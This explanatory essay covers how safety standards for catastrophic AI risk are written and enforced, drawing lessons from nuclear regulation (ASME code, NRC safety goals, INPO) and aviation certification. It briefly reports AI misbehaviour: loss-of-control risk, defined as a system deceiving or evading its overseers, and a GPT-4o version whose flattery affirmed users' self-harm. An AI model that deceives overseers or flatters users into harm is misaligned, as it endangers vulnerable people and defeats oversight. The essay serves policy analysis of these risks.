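# Who writes the safety standards for catastrophic AI risk

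## Why governments cannot yet specify enough protection

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an advanced AI system will cause mass death or economic damage on a comparable scale, or help a person cause it. It is usually divided into three categories. The first is biological and chemical weapons, where a model could guide someone without training through designing and producing a pathogen or poison. The second is cyberattack, where a model could find and exploit weaknesses in software that hospitals, banks or power grids depend on. The third is loss of control, where a system deceives or evades the people who direct it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included all three, along with highly persuasive disinformation, in an early list of dangers from "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

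Laws in the European Union and several US states now require AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to manage catastrophic risks from their models. A developer must address the danger of biological weapons, for example, but no government has yet specified in technical terms which protections are enough. The developers themselves, expert panels, standards bodies, non-profits and auditors are writing those specifications.

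### What a standard is

A standard is a written, shared description of what a product, test or organisation must satisfy. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The US government's definition, which O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung quote in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes definitions of terms, dimensions, test methods and management practices. Private standards development organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), produce most standards. Their committees of industry members and other interested parties work by consensus.

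Some standards are precise enough to be called technical specifications, meaning that two competent inspectors would reach the same verdict. The US federal standard for child car seats, for example, runs to more than 18,000 words and even sets the temperature for washing the crash dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C), according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023).

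Frontier AI developers lack safety standards equivalent to those in some older industries. The first AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system but names no specific test for any of them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured written arguments that a system is safe enough to use), compares frontier AI with carmaking, which has the ISO 26262 standard, and with the British offshore industry, whose operators have had a legal duty to produce safety cases since 1992.

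### One requirement, written three ways

Suppose a government wants to stop general-purpose models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It can write that aim into law in three ways, and each requires the regulator to know different things. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

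A prescriptive, or "technology-based", rule regulates the actions a developer takes. It might require every developer to run a classifier, a second program that screens requests and answers, and to block anything about the pathogens on an official list. Compliance is easy to check because inspectors only need to see whether the classifier is running. But the regulator must already know that classifiers work on every developer's model and will keep working on new ones.

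A performance-based rule sets the result a developer must achieve and leaves the method to the developer. For example, it might prohibit releasing a model that raises a novice's chance of producing a listed pathogen by more than a given amount over what an internet search allows. The regulator then has to measure that increase, but nobody can run an experiment in which novices try to produce the pathogen, so researchers use substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, which gave one group of novices access to several frontier models and another group only ordinary web search, then compared them on biosecurity knowledge tasks. The trial is sensible, but doing well on knowledge tasks is far from producing a working weapon, and a legal limit based on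 the scores would have to assume the size of that gap.

A management-based rule governs how firms plan. It might require each developer to list the ways its model could help a weapon-maker, test for them, choose safeguards, record the results and follow its own plan. The regulator needs to know much less, only enough to tell a serious plan from a token one and to see whether the firm follows it. US food safety law has worked like this since the 1990s. Meat processors identify the points in production where they can stop contamination, set their own limit at each point and keep records, which inspectors review. Such a rule can also be very weak. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out.

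Coglianese and Lazer also argue that performance-based rules require outputs that a government can measure at reasonable cost, while prescriptive rules require an industry with similar firms and stable technology. When neither condition is met, management-based rules are the best remaining option. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) put AI in this category because its uses are too numerous and its harms too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. They would still allow prescriptive rules for narrow, well-understood cases, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

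There is some evidence that management-based rules reduce harm. Toxic air pollution fell in states with prevention-planning laws, and foodborne illness fell after the food safety rules took effect. These results may not carry over to catastrophic AI risk, because a bad plan against an engineered pandemic could go unnoticed for a decade. Health authorities count food poisoning cases every year, so bad food safety plans eventually show up in the figures.

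### How a private text gains legal force

A standard written by a private committee can become law when a regulation cites it and requires firms to follow it, a practice called incorporation by reference. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration often does this with standards from the American National Standards Institute. O'Keefe and colleagues describe privately developed standards as one of the main sources of mandatory safety measures in the United States, and the legally preferred one. They also list drawbacks of the practice. Industry employees fill many of the committee seats, which raises the risk of capture, where a rule-making body favours the interests of those it oversees. The public has little say, and a copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars, though standards incorporated into US regulations are free to read.

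The European Union prefers a softer method, in which lawmakers set general requirements and ask the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to work out the detail. Firms do not have to follow the resulting standards, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take them to comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise. Other firms have to show for themselves that they comply.

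Courts can give a standard legal force even if no statute mentions it. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care has to know what reasonable companies do, and can look to an industry standard to find out. Following the standard can therefore protect a company from liability, though not completely. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to medical malpractice, where expert witnesses help establish what reasonable conduct was, and complying with a standard does not necessarily excuse a doctor who caused harm. If the only detailed texts on frontier AI are the ones developers wrote for themselves, a court may have little else to judge those developers against.

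### Why the text is hard to write

All of these routes depend on a text worth citing. Such a text is hard to write partly because evaluations, the tests everyone relies on, measure what a model can do. Testers give a model automated question sets, ask specialists to coax dangerous help out of it (red-teaming), or run trials with novices like the one above. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a model's abilities are only the source of a risk. Harm also requires someone to attempt it and complete a whole chain of steps. The paper therefore splits each scenario into three estimates: how often someone starts the chain, how likely the chain is to be completed, and how much harm results.

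Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to build a weapon with a model's help, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success kills 100,000 people. Expected deaths are then 1,000 a year. If the number of attempts and the success rate could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, expected deaths could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 a year. A capability test helps estimate only the success rate, and only in part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the same researchers, applies their method to hacking, using estimates from a panel of human experts and, as an experiment, from language models simulating experts. The researchers see the work as a first step from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment, a change that nuclear power and aviation have already made.

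It is hard to measure what an AI model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. It gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most assessments look at one model in isolation, and that more realistic ones are often slow and costly and can create security risks.

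Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why this problem is worse for general-purpose models than for older AI. A tool that predicts one thing, such as loan defaults, has a clear target, a bounded set of inputs and known right answers, so different evaluators can reproduce each other's results. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers measure broad qualities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly connected to performance on a specific real job. Wang and colleagues conclude that law should mostly regulate uses rather than models. That is good advice for lending or hiring, where a bank or an employer is accountable for the use. It does much less to stop someone who builds a weapon without seeking permission.

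No one has a good estimate of how much a safeguard helps, either. A developer can add a filter and report that skilled testers failed to get past it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, urges caution about such results because they depend on how inventive the testers were, and real users will type things the testers never did. The problem persisted in 2026, since that year's Singapore finding covers harmful behaviour, which filters are meant to change, as well as capability. A specification would need something close to the share of attacks a safeguard prevents, and a report that testers failed does not provide that.

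Committees that work by consensus also usually need years to write a standard. The European committees missed their early 2025 target for standards under the EU's AI Act. Developers replace their leading models within weeks or months and change them between releases, so a committee that begins with today's best model will vote on its text several models later. Coglianese and Crum count these frequent changes among the main reasons why fixed rules fit AI badly. The Singapore Consensus suggests that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months.

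Firms hold much of the relevant knowledge. They have the models before release, the training data, the unpublished test results and the records of attempted misuse. Coglianese and Crum note that regulators can know less than developers, and Coglianese and Lazer observed earlier that firms have no natural motive to share such knowledge. If a government asks developers to help draft a rule, it depends for its facts on the people the rule will bind.

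Finally, governments have no accident record to work from, whereas engineers in older industries could learn from crashes and fires. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI is different in kind, because many of its potential harms have never happened and nobody can list all the relevant events in advance. More testing alone won't solve this, since showing that a failure is extremely rare takes an impractical number of trials. The paper proposes writing plausible catastrophes down as scenarios, then having analysts estimate the losses and probability of each by carefully questioning people who know the field.

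### What the experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, but experts estimated severity only for those they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to something like democratic norms.

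The experts did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations" (cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations). The average probabilities of catastrophe for the risks closest to the three usual categories were as follows.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
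| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least 5%.

These estimates cover more than the chance of a million deaths. A $100 billion loss also counts as a catastrophe, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause one without killing anybody. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as around 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel also consisted of risk specialists rating their own specialities, some of whom had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than their peers and be less well calibrated than trained forecasters. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is the estimate that matters most. The fall from 21% to 12% is also hard to interpret,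 because the survey deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies, and it had no question about which mitigations work. The study is decent evidence that people who know the field are alarmed, but a regulator could not use the 12% figure in a rule.

The panel was clearer about who should deal with these risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. "Governance actors", a group that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies, received the same ratings for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI got 2 to 3 for most risks, although the experts judged them and users the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues reason that a safeguard in the model itself can reduce many risks at once, whereas action by users would come too late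 for the worst harms. They do not think voluntary action is enough, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the disadvantage alone while everyone shares the benefit.

### What is acceptable, and what a developer can show

Saeri and colleagues also say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This concerns how much risk a society should accept, which is easily confused with the separate question of how a developer could show that its system stays below that level.

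How much risk to accept is a public choice. Kasirzadeh asks whether the threshold for a catastrophe should be 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and treats this as a question of authority and of who gets to put a value on human life. Existing thresholds vary widely. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, referred to thousands of deaths, while the Delphi study used more than a million. No experiment will settle which is right. Showing that a model meets the chosen level of risk is technical work. A company that decides for itself what level of danger calls for stronger safeguards is making the public choice as well as doing the technical work.

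The division is not exact, because some technical decisions also involve value judgements. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of "robustness", which requires deciding how thoroughly to test a system and which situations to test first. Still, a legislature could set a tolerable level of risk this year without knowing how to measure it, much as it could set a budget before seeing the bids.

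A government may be unable to specify protection, or it may choose not to. The inability is real. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that the countries it assessed have made the most progress in building institutions and are weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. But a government without a technical specification can still name a risk level, demand plans, insist on access to test results and fund better measurement. If it does none of these, the state of the science is a poor excuse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for risk management measures for the most capable models, but placed no directly binding requirements on AI firms. President Trump rescinded it, although no gap in measurement required him to.

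Since governments have left so much of the content to others, for either reason, the character of any safety regime depends on the arrangement that supplies it. Five questions bring that out, and they apply as well to a reactor code or a laboratory manual as to an AI company's policy:

1. Who drafts the standard?
2. Who gives it legal force?
3. Who checks compliance?
4. Who pays for the drafting and the checking?
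5. What happens when the arrangement fails?

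## Nuclear power: engineering codes and industry inspection

Nuclear power started with a similar gap. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but Congress did not define the phrase and left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to work out what it meant in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator in the 1970s and still works under the same wording, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

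Regulators have never written a general definition of adequate protection either. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners said it was a finding to be made case by case for each plant and site, and saw no need to define it further. In practice, the NRC relies on a large body of specific requirements. If a plant complies with them, the NRC presumes that the public has adequate protection, though it can demand more when it learns of a new hazard.

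Those requirements took decades to build up. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how the AEC began with "licensing by order", in which staff judged each application against broad qualitative requirements. This was easy to set up, but each review took a lot of work and applicants could not predict the result. The AEC and then the NRC gradually turned their precedents into regulations, which made licensing more predictable but awkward for designs the rules weren't written for. The transition badly disrupted plants under construction in the 1970s, because changing requirements forced redesigns.

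The early regulators also had no way to calculate how likely an accident was. In 1956 the AEC told Congress that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents acceptably unlikely, and containing the consequences if one happened. Engineers picked a set of severe hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and checked that the plant could withstand it. Nobody directly asked how safe a plant needed to be. An AI developer that builds safeguards against a list of imagined misuses works in much the same way.

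### How an engineers' code became federal law

Much of the engineering detail came from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which had been writing boiler rules since before nuclear power existed. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state wrote boiler rules two years later. Other states wrote different ones, and in 1911 ASME appointed a committee to draft a uniform code. The first edition is dated 1914, and ASME added a section for nuclear vessels in 1963. In 1971 the AEC made the code binding on nuclear plants by incorporating it by reference into a regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a.

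The code is a technical specification, with tests precise enough that two inspectors reading the same gauge will agree on whether a reactor vessel passed. For example, the manufacturer must test the vessel with water at 1.25 times its design pressure or more, so a vessel designed for 2,500 pounds per square inch must withstand at least 3,125.

Volunteers from manufacturers, electricity companies, insurers, consultancies and government write the code, and ASME limits how many committee votes any one interest can hold. Their employers pay for their time, and ASME sells the text. ASME also certifies the manufacturers. An inspector from an outside agency, often an insurance company, must approve each vessel before it gets the code stamp. The NRC therefore relies on people in the private sector for the drafting and much of the checking, but its own engineers sit on the committees and know enough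 to disagree with them.

A new edition of ASME's code has no legal force over nuclear plants until the NRC adopts it through a federal rule. After ASME published the 2021 edition, NRC staff reviewed the changes to decide which to accept, which to accept with conditions and which to leave out. The agency then published a proposal and took public comments. The final rule, the NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021-2022 Code Editions* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on August 30, 2024, and took effect on September 30.

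The NRC's conditions can be very specific. One long-standing condition in 50.55a stops applicants from using some of the code's stress provisions for pipe welds with a leg (the side of the weld's triangular cross-section) shorter than 1.09 times the thickness of the pipe wall. The committee had voted for those provisions, but the NRC's engineers did not accept them for small welds. A regulator without its own welding experts would have had to rely on the committee's judgment.

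Existing plants must update their testing and inspection programmes, but they do not have to rebuild their equipment for each new edition of the code. The updates used to be due every ten years. A July 2024 rule lets plants keep one edition for two consecutive inspection intervals, according to NIST's database of standards in federal regulations (NIST, 2024).

Between editions, ASME can also issue a "code case", a short alternative to part of the code. The NRC (2024) planned a faster procedure for uncontroversial code cases that need no conditions. It published a batch of these in September 2025, and the NRC (2026) confirmed that plants could use them from January 26, 2026. Adopting a full edition can still take three years, which is tolerable for steel vessels that operate for decades. The NRC was proposing to adopt the 2023 edition, again with conditions, and taking comments until April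 28, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Tweaks Boiler Codes for Safer Nuclear Boilers*.

### Putting a number on the risk

Engineers can use the ASME code to check whether a vessel is strong enough for its design pressure, but not to estimate how likely the whole plant is to kill someone. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by how often accidents of a given size would happen, but engineers had no accepted method for calculating those frequencies.

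The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, known by its report number WASH-1400, estimated how often a reactor core would melt. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his team started with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They estimated failure rates for pumps, valves and human operators and multiplied them along each path. As a hypothetical example, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling failed one time in 100, that path would melt a core once in 100,000 years. The team added up the paths and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

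The AI risk models described earlier also split a disaster into steps and estimate each one, but Rasmussen had industrial failure records for many of his components. Even so, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. On March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Although its totals were uncertain, WASH-1400's method had been useful because it had identified small leaks and human error as larger contributors to the risk than the giant pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

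After the accident, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, pressed the agency to set numerical goals. The panel's 1980 proposal separated estimating risk from deciding how much risk to accept, a task the NRC history calls predominantly social and political. The panel suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent one delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent one early death. It also wanted to count many deaths in one accident as slightly worse than the same number spread over many small accidents. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published draft goals in 1982. It tested a revised version for two years and issued the final statement in August 1986.

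One of the 1986 goals is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. A 2007 NRC study of licensing for new reactor designs, NUREG-1860, puts the ordinary risk, from car crashes, falls and other accidents, at about 5 in 10,000 a year. The limit is therefore:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year, or 1 in 2 million.

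If 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant, about one of them dies in an ordinary accident each year. The goal allows the reactor to cause an average of one death among nearby residents every thousand years.

Nobody can check such a rate by counting deaths, so the NRC uses intermediate targets that engineers can calculate. The chance of severe core damage should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, and the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten of those accidents. Together, these limits allow a large release about once in 100,000 years. NUREG-1860 multiplies that rate by a 3% chance that an early release kills a given person nearby, a figure based on an earlier study of a plant in Virginia. The result is a risk of 3 in 10 million a year, just inside the goal.

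The 1986 statement also proposed another intermediate target, that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years, but it didn't specify how large. NRC staff spent years trying to define the term, but every definition they tried made the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The commissioners let them stop trying in June 1993.

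The goals also don't cover contaminated land or economic loss. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material as well, because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The agency with the most experience of numerical safety goals therefore applied them only to accidents, while much of the concern about advanced AI is about deliberate attacks.

### What legal force the goals have

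No plant has to meet the safety goals to get a licence. The commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements, although a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health goals. They wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. Travers (2001), the NRC's senior staff official, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the 1986 statement was not a regulation but influenced how the agency decides on "backfits", improvements that it orders at existing plants.

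In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter, a federal appeals court barred the NRC from considering cost when it determines what adequate protection requires or enforces that standard. For a backfit that goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the expense. Staff treat a cut of at least 1 in 10,000 a year in the chance of core damage as clearly substantial. At a plant that already meets the core damage target, the chance is too low to be cut by that much, so staff have to make a harder case for improving the plant. The goals therefore limit what the regulator can ask for, even though they do not bind operators.

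In March 2023 NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule for advanced reactors that would have made the health goals a licensing requirement for the first time. The commissioners rejected that requirement. Commissioner David Wright wanted each applicant to propose and justify its own measure of risk. White thinks the draft was less flexible than it looked, because an applicant could only show that it met the goals by producing a detailed probabilistic risk assessment. On that reading, the rule would have prescribed a method as well as a result.

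### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

Neither the ASME code nor the safety goals cover how well people run a plant. In 1987 the advisory committee told the NRC that the agency needed a separate objective for plant operation, because risk calculations mostly reflected a plant's design. The commissioners agreed that operation was vital to safety but said nobody could quantify it in the same way. By then a private body had been inspecting operations for several years.

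The accident at Three Mile Island led to that body's creation. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, which investigated for six months. Its *Overall Conclusion* was that preventing another such accident would take fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes, at the NRC as well as in the industry. The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the Three Mile Island crew.

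The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict standards from the regulator. But the commission also thought a company could meet every government requirement and still be unsafe, so it said the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the electricity companies were already setting up, could do this. INPO opened in Atlanta in December 1979, and every company with a US nuclear plant joined. Its members' dues fund it.

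Some people in the industry thought companies hardly needed outside pressure, since an accident would destroy a very expensive plant. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued in 1981 that protecting this investment could require more safety than the public would demand. He conceded that the argument did not cover containment buildings or remote sites, which protect the neighbours but not the reactor, and wanted the NRC to set the rules for those. He also wanted the NRC to check that companies really acted in their own financial interest. The accident at Three Mile Island happened even though its owner had the same financial incentive to avoid one.

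INPO writes performance objectives for operations, maintenance, training and management, and inspects plants against them. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends about two weeks at each site, watching crews work and interviewing them. If the team finds a serious enough gap, INPO writes an "area for improvement" that describes the problem and its causes, then works with the plant to fix it, as Jeff Place of INPO explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also monitors plants between visits and circulates reports on accidents and near misses, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse in 1977 reaches other crews.

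INPO gives each plant a confidential overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants must answer for them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and knew less about two of its coal units. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the electricity companies, requires INPO membership and considers INPO ratings when it sets premiums.

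INPO's standards are not law, but the NRC came close to treating them as law for training. In 1982 Congress told the agency to set training requirements for plant workers, and the NRC issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation programme. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had wanted the requirements to be mandatory. The NRC issued a binding rule in 1993 and continued to accept INPO accreditation as a way to meet it.

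### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO. Rees interviewed people at INPO and the electricity companies, and took his title from their belief that one company's accident could ruin them all. He argued that INPO had turned separate companies into a community with common standards, in which executives cared about their standing with their peers. He explains well how this peer pressure worked. His book is weaker evidence that it made plants safer, because many of the people he interviewed had a stake in INPO's reputation and there was no similar group of US plants outside INPO to compare them with.

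The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of his argument. INPO had criticised its management for years and pressed executives at its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to make changes, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room, and within a week it ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC's own inspectors, who worked at the site, had not stopped the sleeping either.

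INPO became much more forceful after the shutdown. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing assessment of its management and its recovery plan. The company's president and chairman left soon afterwards, and the first of the two reactors did not restart until 1989. INPO had identified the bad management well before the NRC acted, but it could not make the company change while the reactors were running and earning money.

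At Davis-Besse, both INPO and the NRC missed serious corrosion. Boric acid in the reactor's cooling water leaked through a cracked nozzle and ate into the steel lid of the reactor vessel for years. Workers photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000, but the company did not remove them all or find their source. In March 2002 a repair crew discovered a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick, which was not designed to hold that pressure, was holding back water at about 2,200 pounds per square inch. INPO's teams had visited the plant while the corrosion was under way, and the NRC's published indicators had shown a plant in good condition.

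The NRC could have found the hole sooner. It knew by 2001 that similar nozzles were cracking at other plants, and it asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the company expense.

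The ASME code also had a gap, because it allowed inspectors to look for leaks without removing the insulation that covered the lid. The NRC ordered closer inspections in 2003, ASME wrote a code case for them, and the NRC made it compulsory in 2008, with conditions of its own. The private committee and the regulator corrected the standard, but only six years after a near disaster. INPO responded in 2004 with principles on safety culture, since the deeper failure was that people at the plant had stopped asking where the rust came from.

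### Did INPO make plants safer?

US reactors have run far better since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year. These figures are relevant to safety because a plant that breaks down more often also has to rely on its emergency systems more often.

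It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because there are no US plants outside it to compare. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, including better control rooms and operator training. Operators learned from experience, and some weak plants closed for good in the 1990s, which raised the average. Companies also gained a stronger financial reason to keep reactors running when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and ownership consolidation were associated with a roughly 10% increase in operating performance. Plants in other countries improved too, but they are a poor comparison because a sister organisation has run similar peer reviews worldwide since 1989.

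The US record of about 45 years without another meltdown cannot distinguish between reactors that meet the NRC's safety target and reactors that are twice as dangerous. The target is a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980. If they had exactly met the target, the expected number of such accidents would be 0.45, and the chance of seeing none about 64%. If they had been twice as dangerous, the chance of seeing none would still be about 41%.

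### Secrecy, and what INPO depended on

A common-sense complaint about INPO is that its secrecy protects bad operators. People who live near a plant cannot find out that INPO has rated it poorly, nor can voters or investors who might put pressure on its owner. For example, INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom stayed private for years while the company largely ignored them.

INPO argues that confidentiality lets plant staff talk freely, because they know their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. If the reports were published, it says, operators would hide problems and inspectors would soften their criticism. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public interest group, sued in the 1980s for INPO reports that the NRC held. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 1992, deciding that the government could withhold information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally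 make public. INPO's argument is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders cannot compare the reports with what happened later. Publication does not reliably expose problems either, since Davis-Besse's public indicators were reassuring despite the problems there.

The secrecy is less worrying because the NRC can see some of what INPO finds. GAO (1991), the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the relationship at the request of two members of Congress, who thought INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's work if the agency used them properly. Without a public regulator that can read the reports critically and act on them, confidential ratings would leave the industry as the only judge of its own safety.

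INPO also had unusual advantages. It dealt with only a few dozen companies, so their chief executives could meet in one room and know who was failing. For most of INPO's early history, those companies were regional monopolies, so they could share operating lessons without helping a rival. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but they compete directly and guard their technical knowledge.

The nuclear companies also recognized that what one company does affects them all, and the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for INPO to this. They had just seen it happen after Three Mile Island, when companies that had nothing to do with the accident faced new safety costs and public hostility. They therefore gave INPO the authority to press individual members, while each company remained responsible for the safety of its own plants.

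The NRC could close a plant, so a chief executive who ignored INPO's advice risked a shutdown that would cost far more than fixing the problem. This gave INPO more influence than its own powers could. The threat depended on the NRC's willingness to act, which varied. The agency shut Peach Bottom within a week of learning that operators were asleep on duty, but it let Davis-Besse keep running after its own staff had drafted a shutdown order.

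## Aviation: software standards and delegated certification

Aviation regulators quantify how rarely an aircraft system may cause a disaster. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner design, requires any catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that kills more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document from 2024, defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A fleet of 4,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 83 years to fly a billion hours.

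### Where one in a billion came from

The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on a real aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally:

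10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Nobody had counted the 100 failures. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the probability figure ever since, because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It treats the figure as an aid to judgment. The words "extremely improbable" are in the regulation and bind manufacturers, while the figure appears only in the guidance. Meeting the figure isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

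For hardware, engineers can show that a design meets the target by multiplying failure rates, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. Under the regulation, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a critical part needs a backup. If the part fails once in a million hours, and the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours.

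Regulators were slow to address hidden failures like the broken backup. Under criteria from 1970, the FAA could certify an aircraft with a hidden fault that needed only one more failure to cause a crash. An advisory group recommended consistent limits in 2010, and European regulators adopted them in January 2020. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the American version of the rule, took effect in September 2024.

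### Why testing cannot demonstrate it for software

Software does not wear out. A bug is present from the first day and causes a failure when the right inputs arrive, so engineers can only talk about how often that happens. If it happens at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Suppose a test has run for n hours and nothing has gone wrong. The highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of such a clean run is the solution of:

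e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n.

To bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to one per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one test unit. A thousand units running in parallel would still need 340 years. If the software fails during that time and a programmer fixes it, the count starts again.

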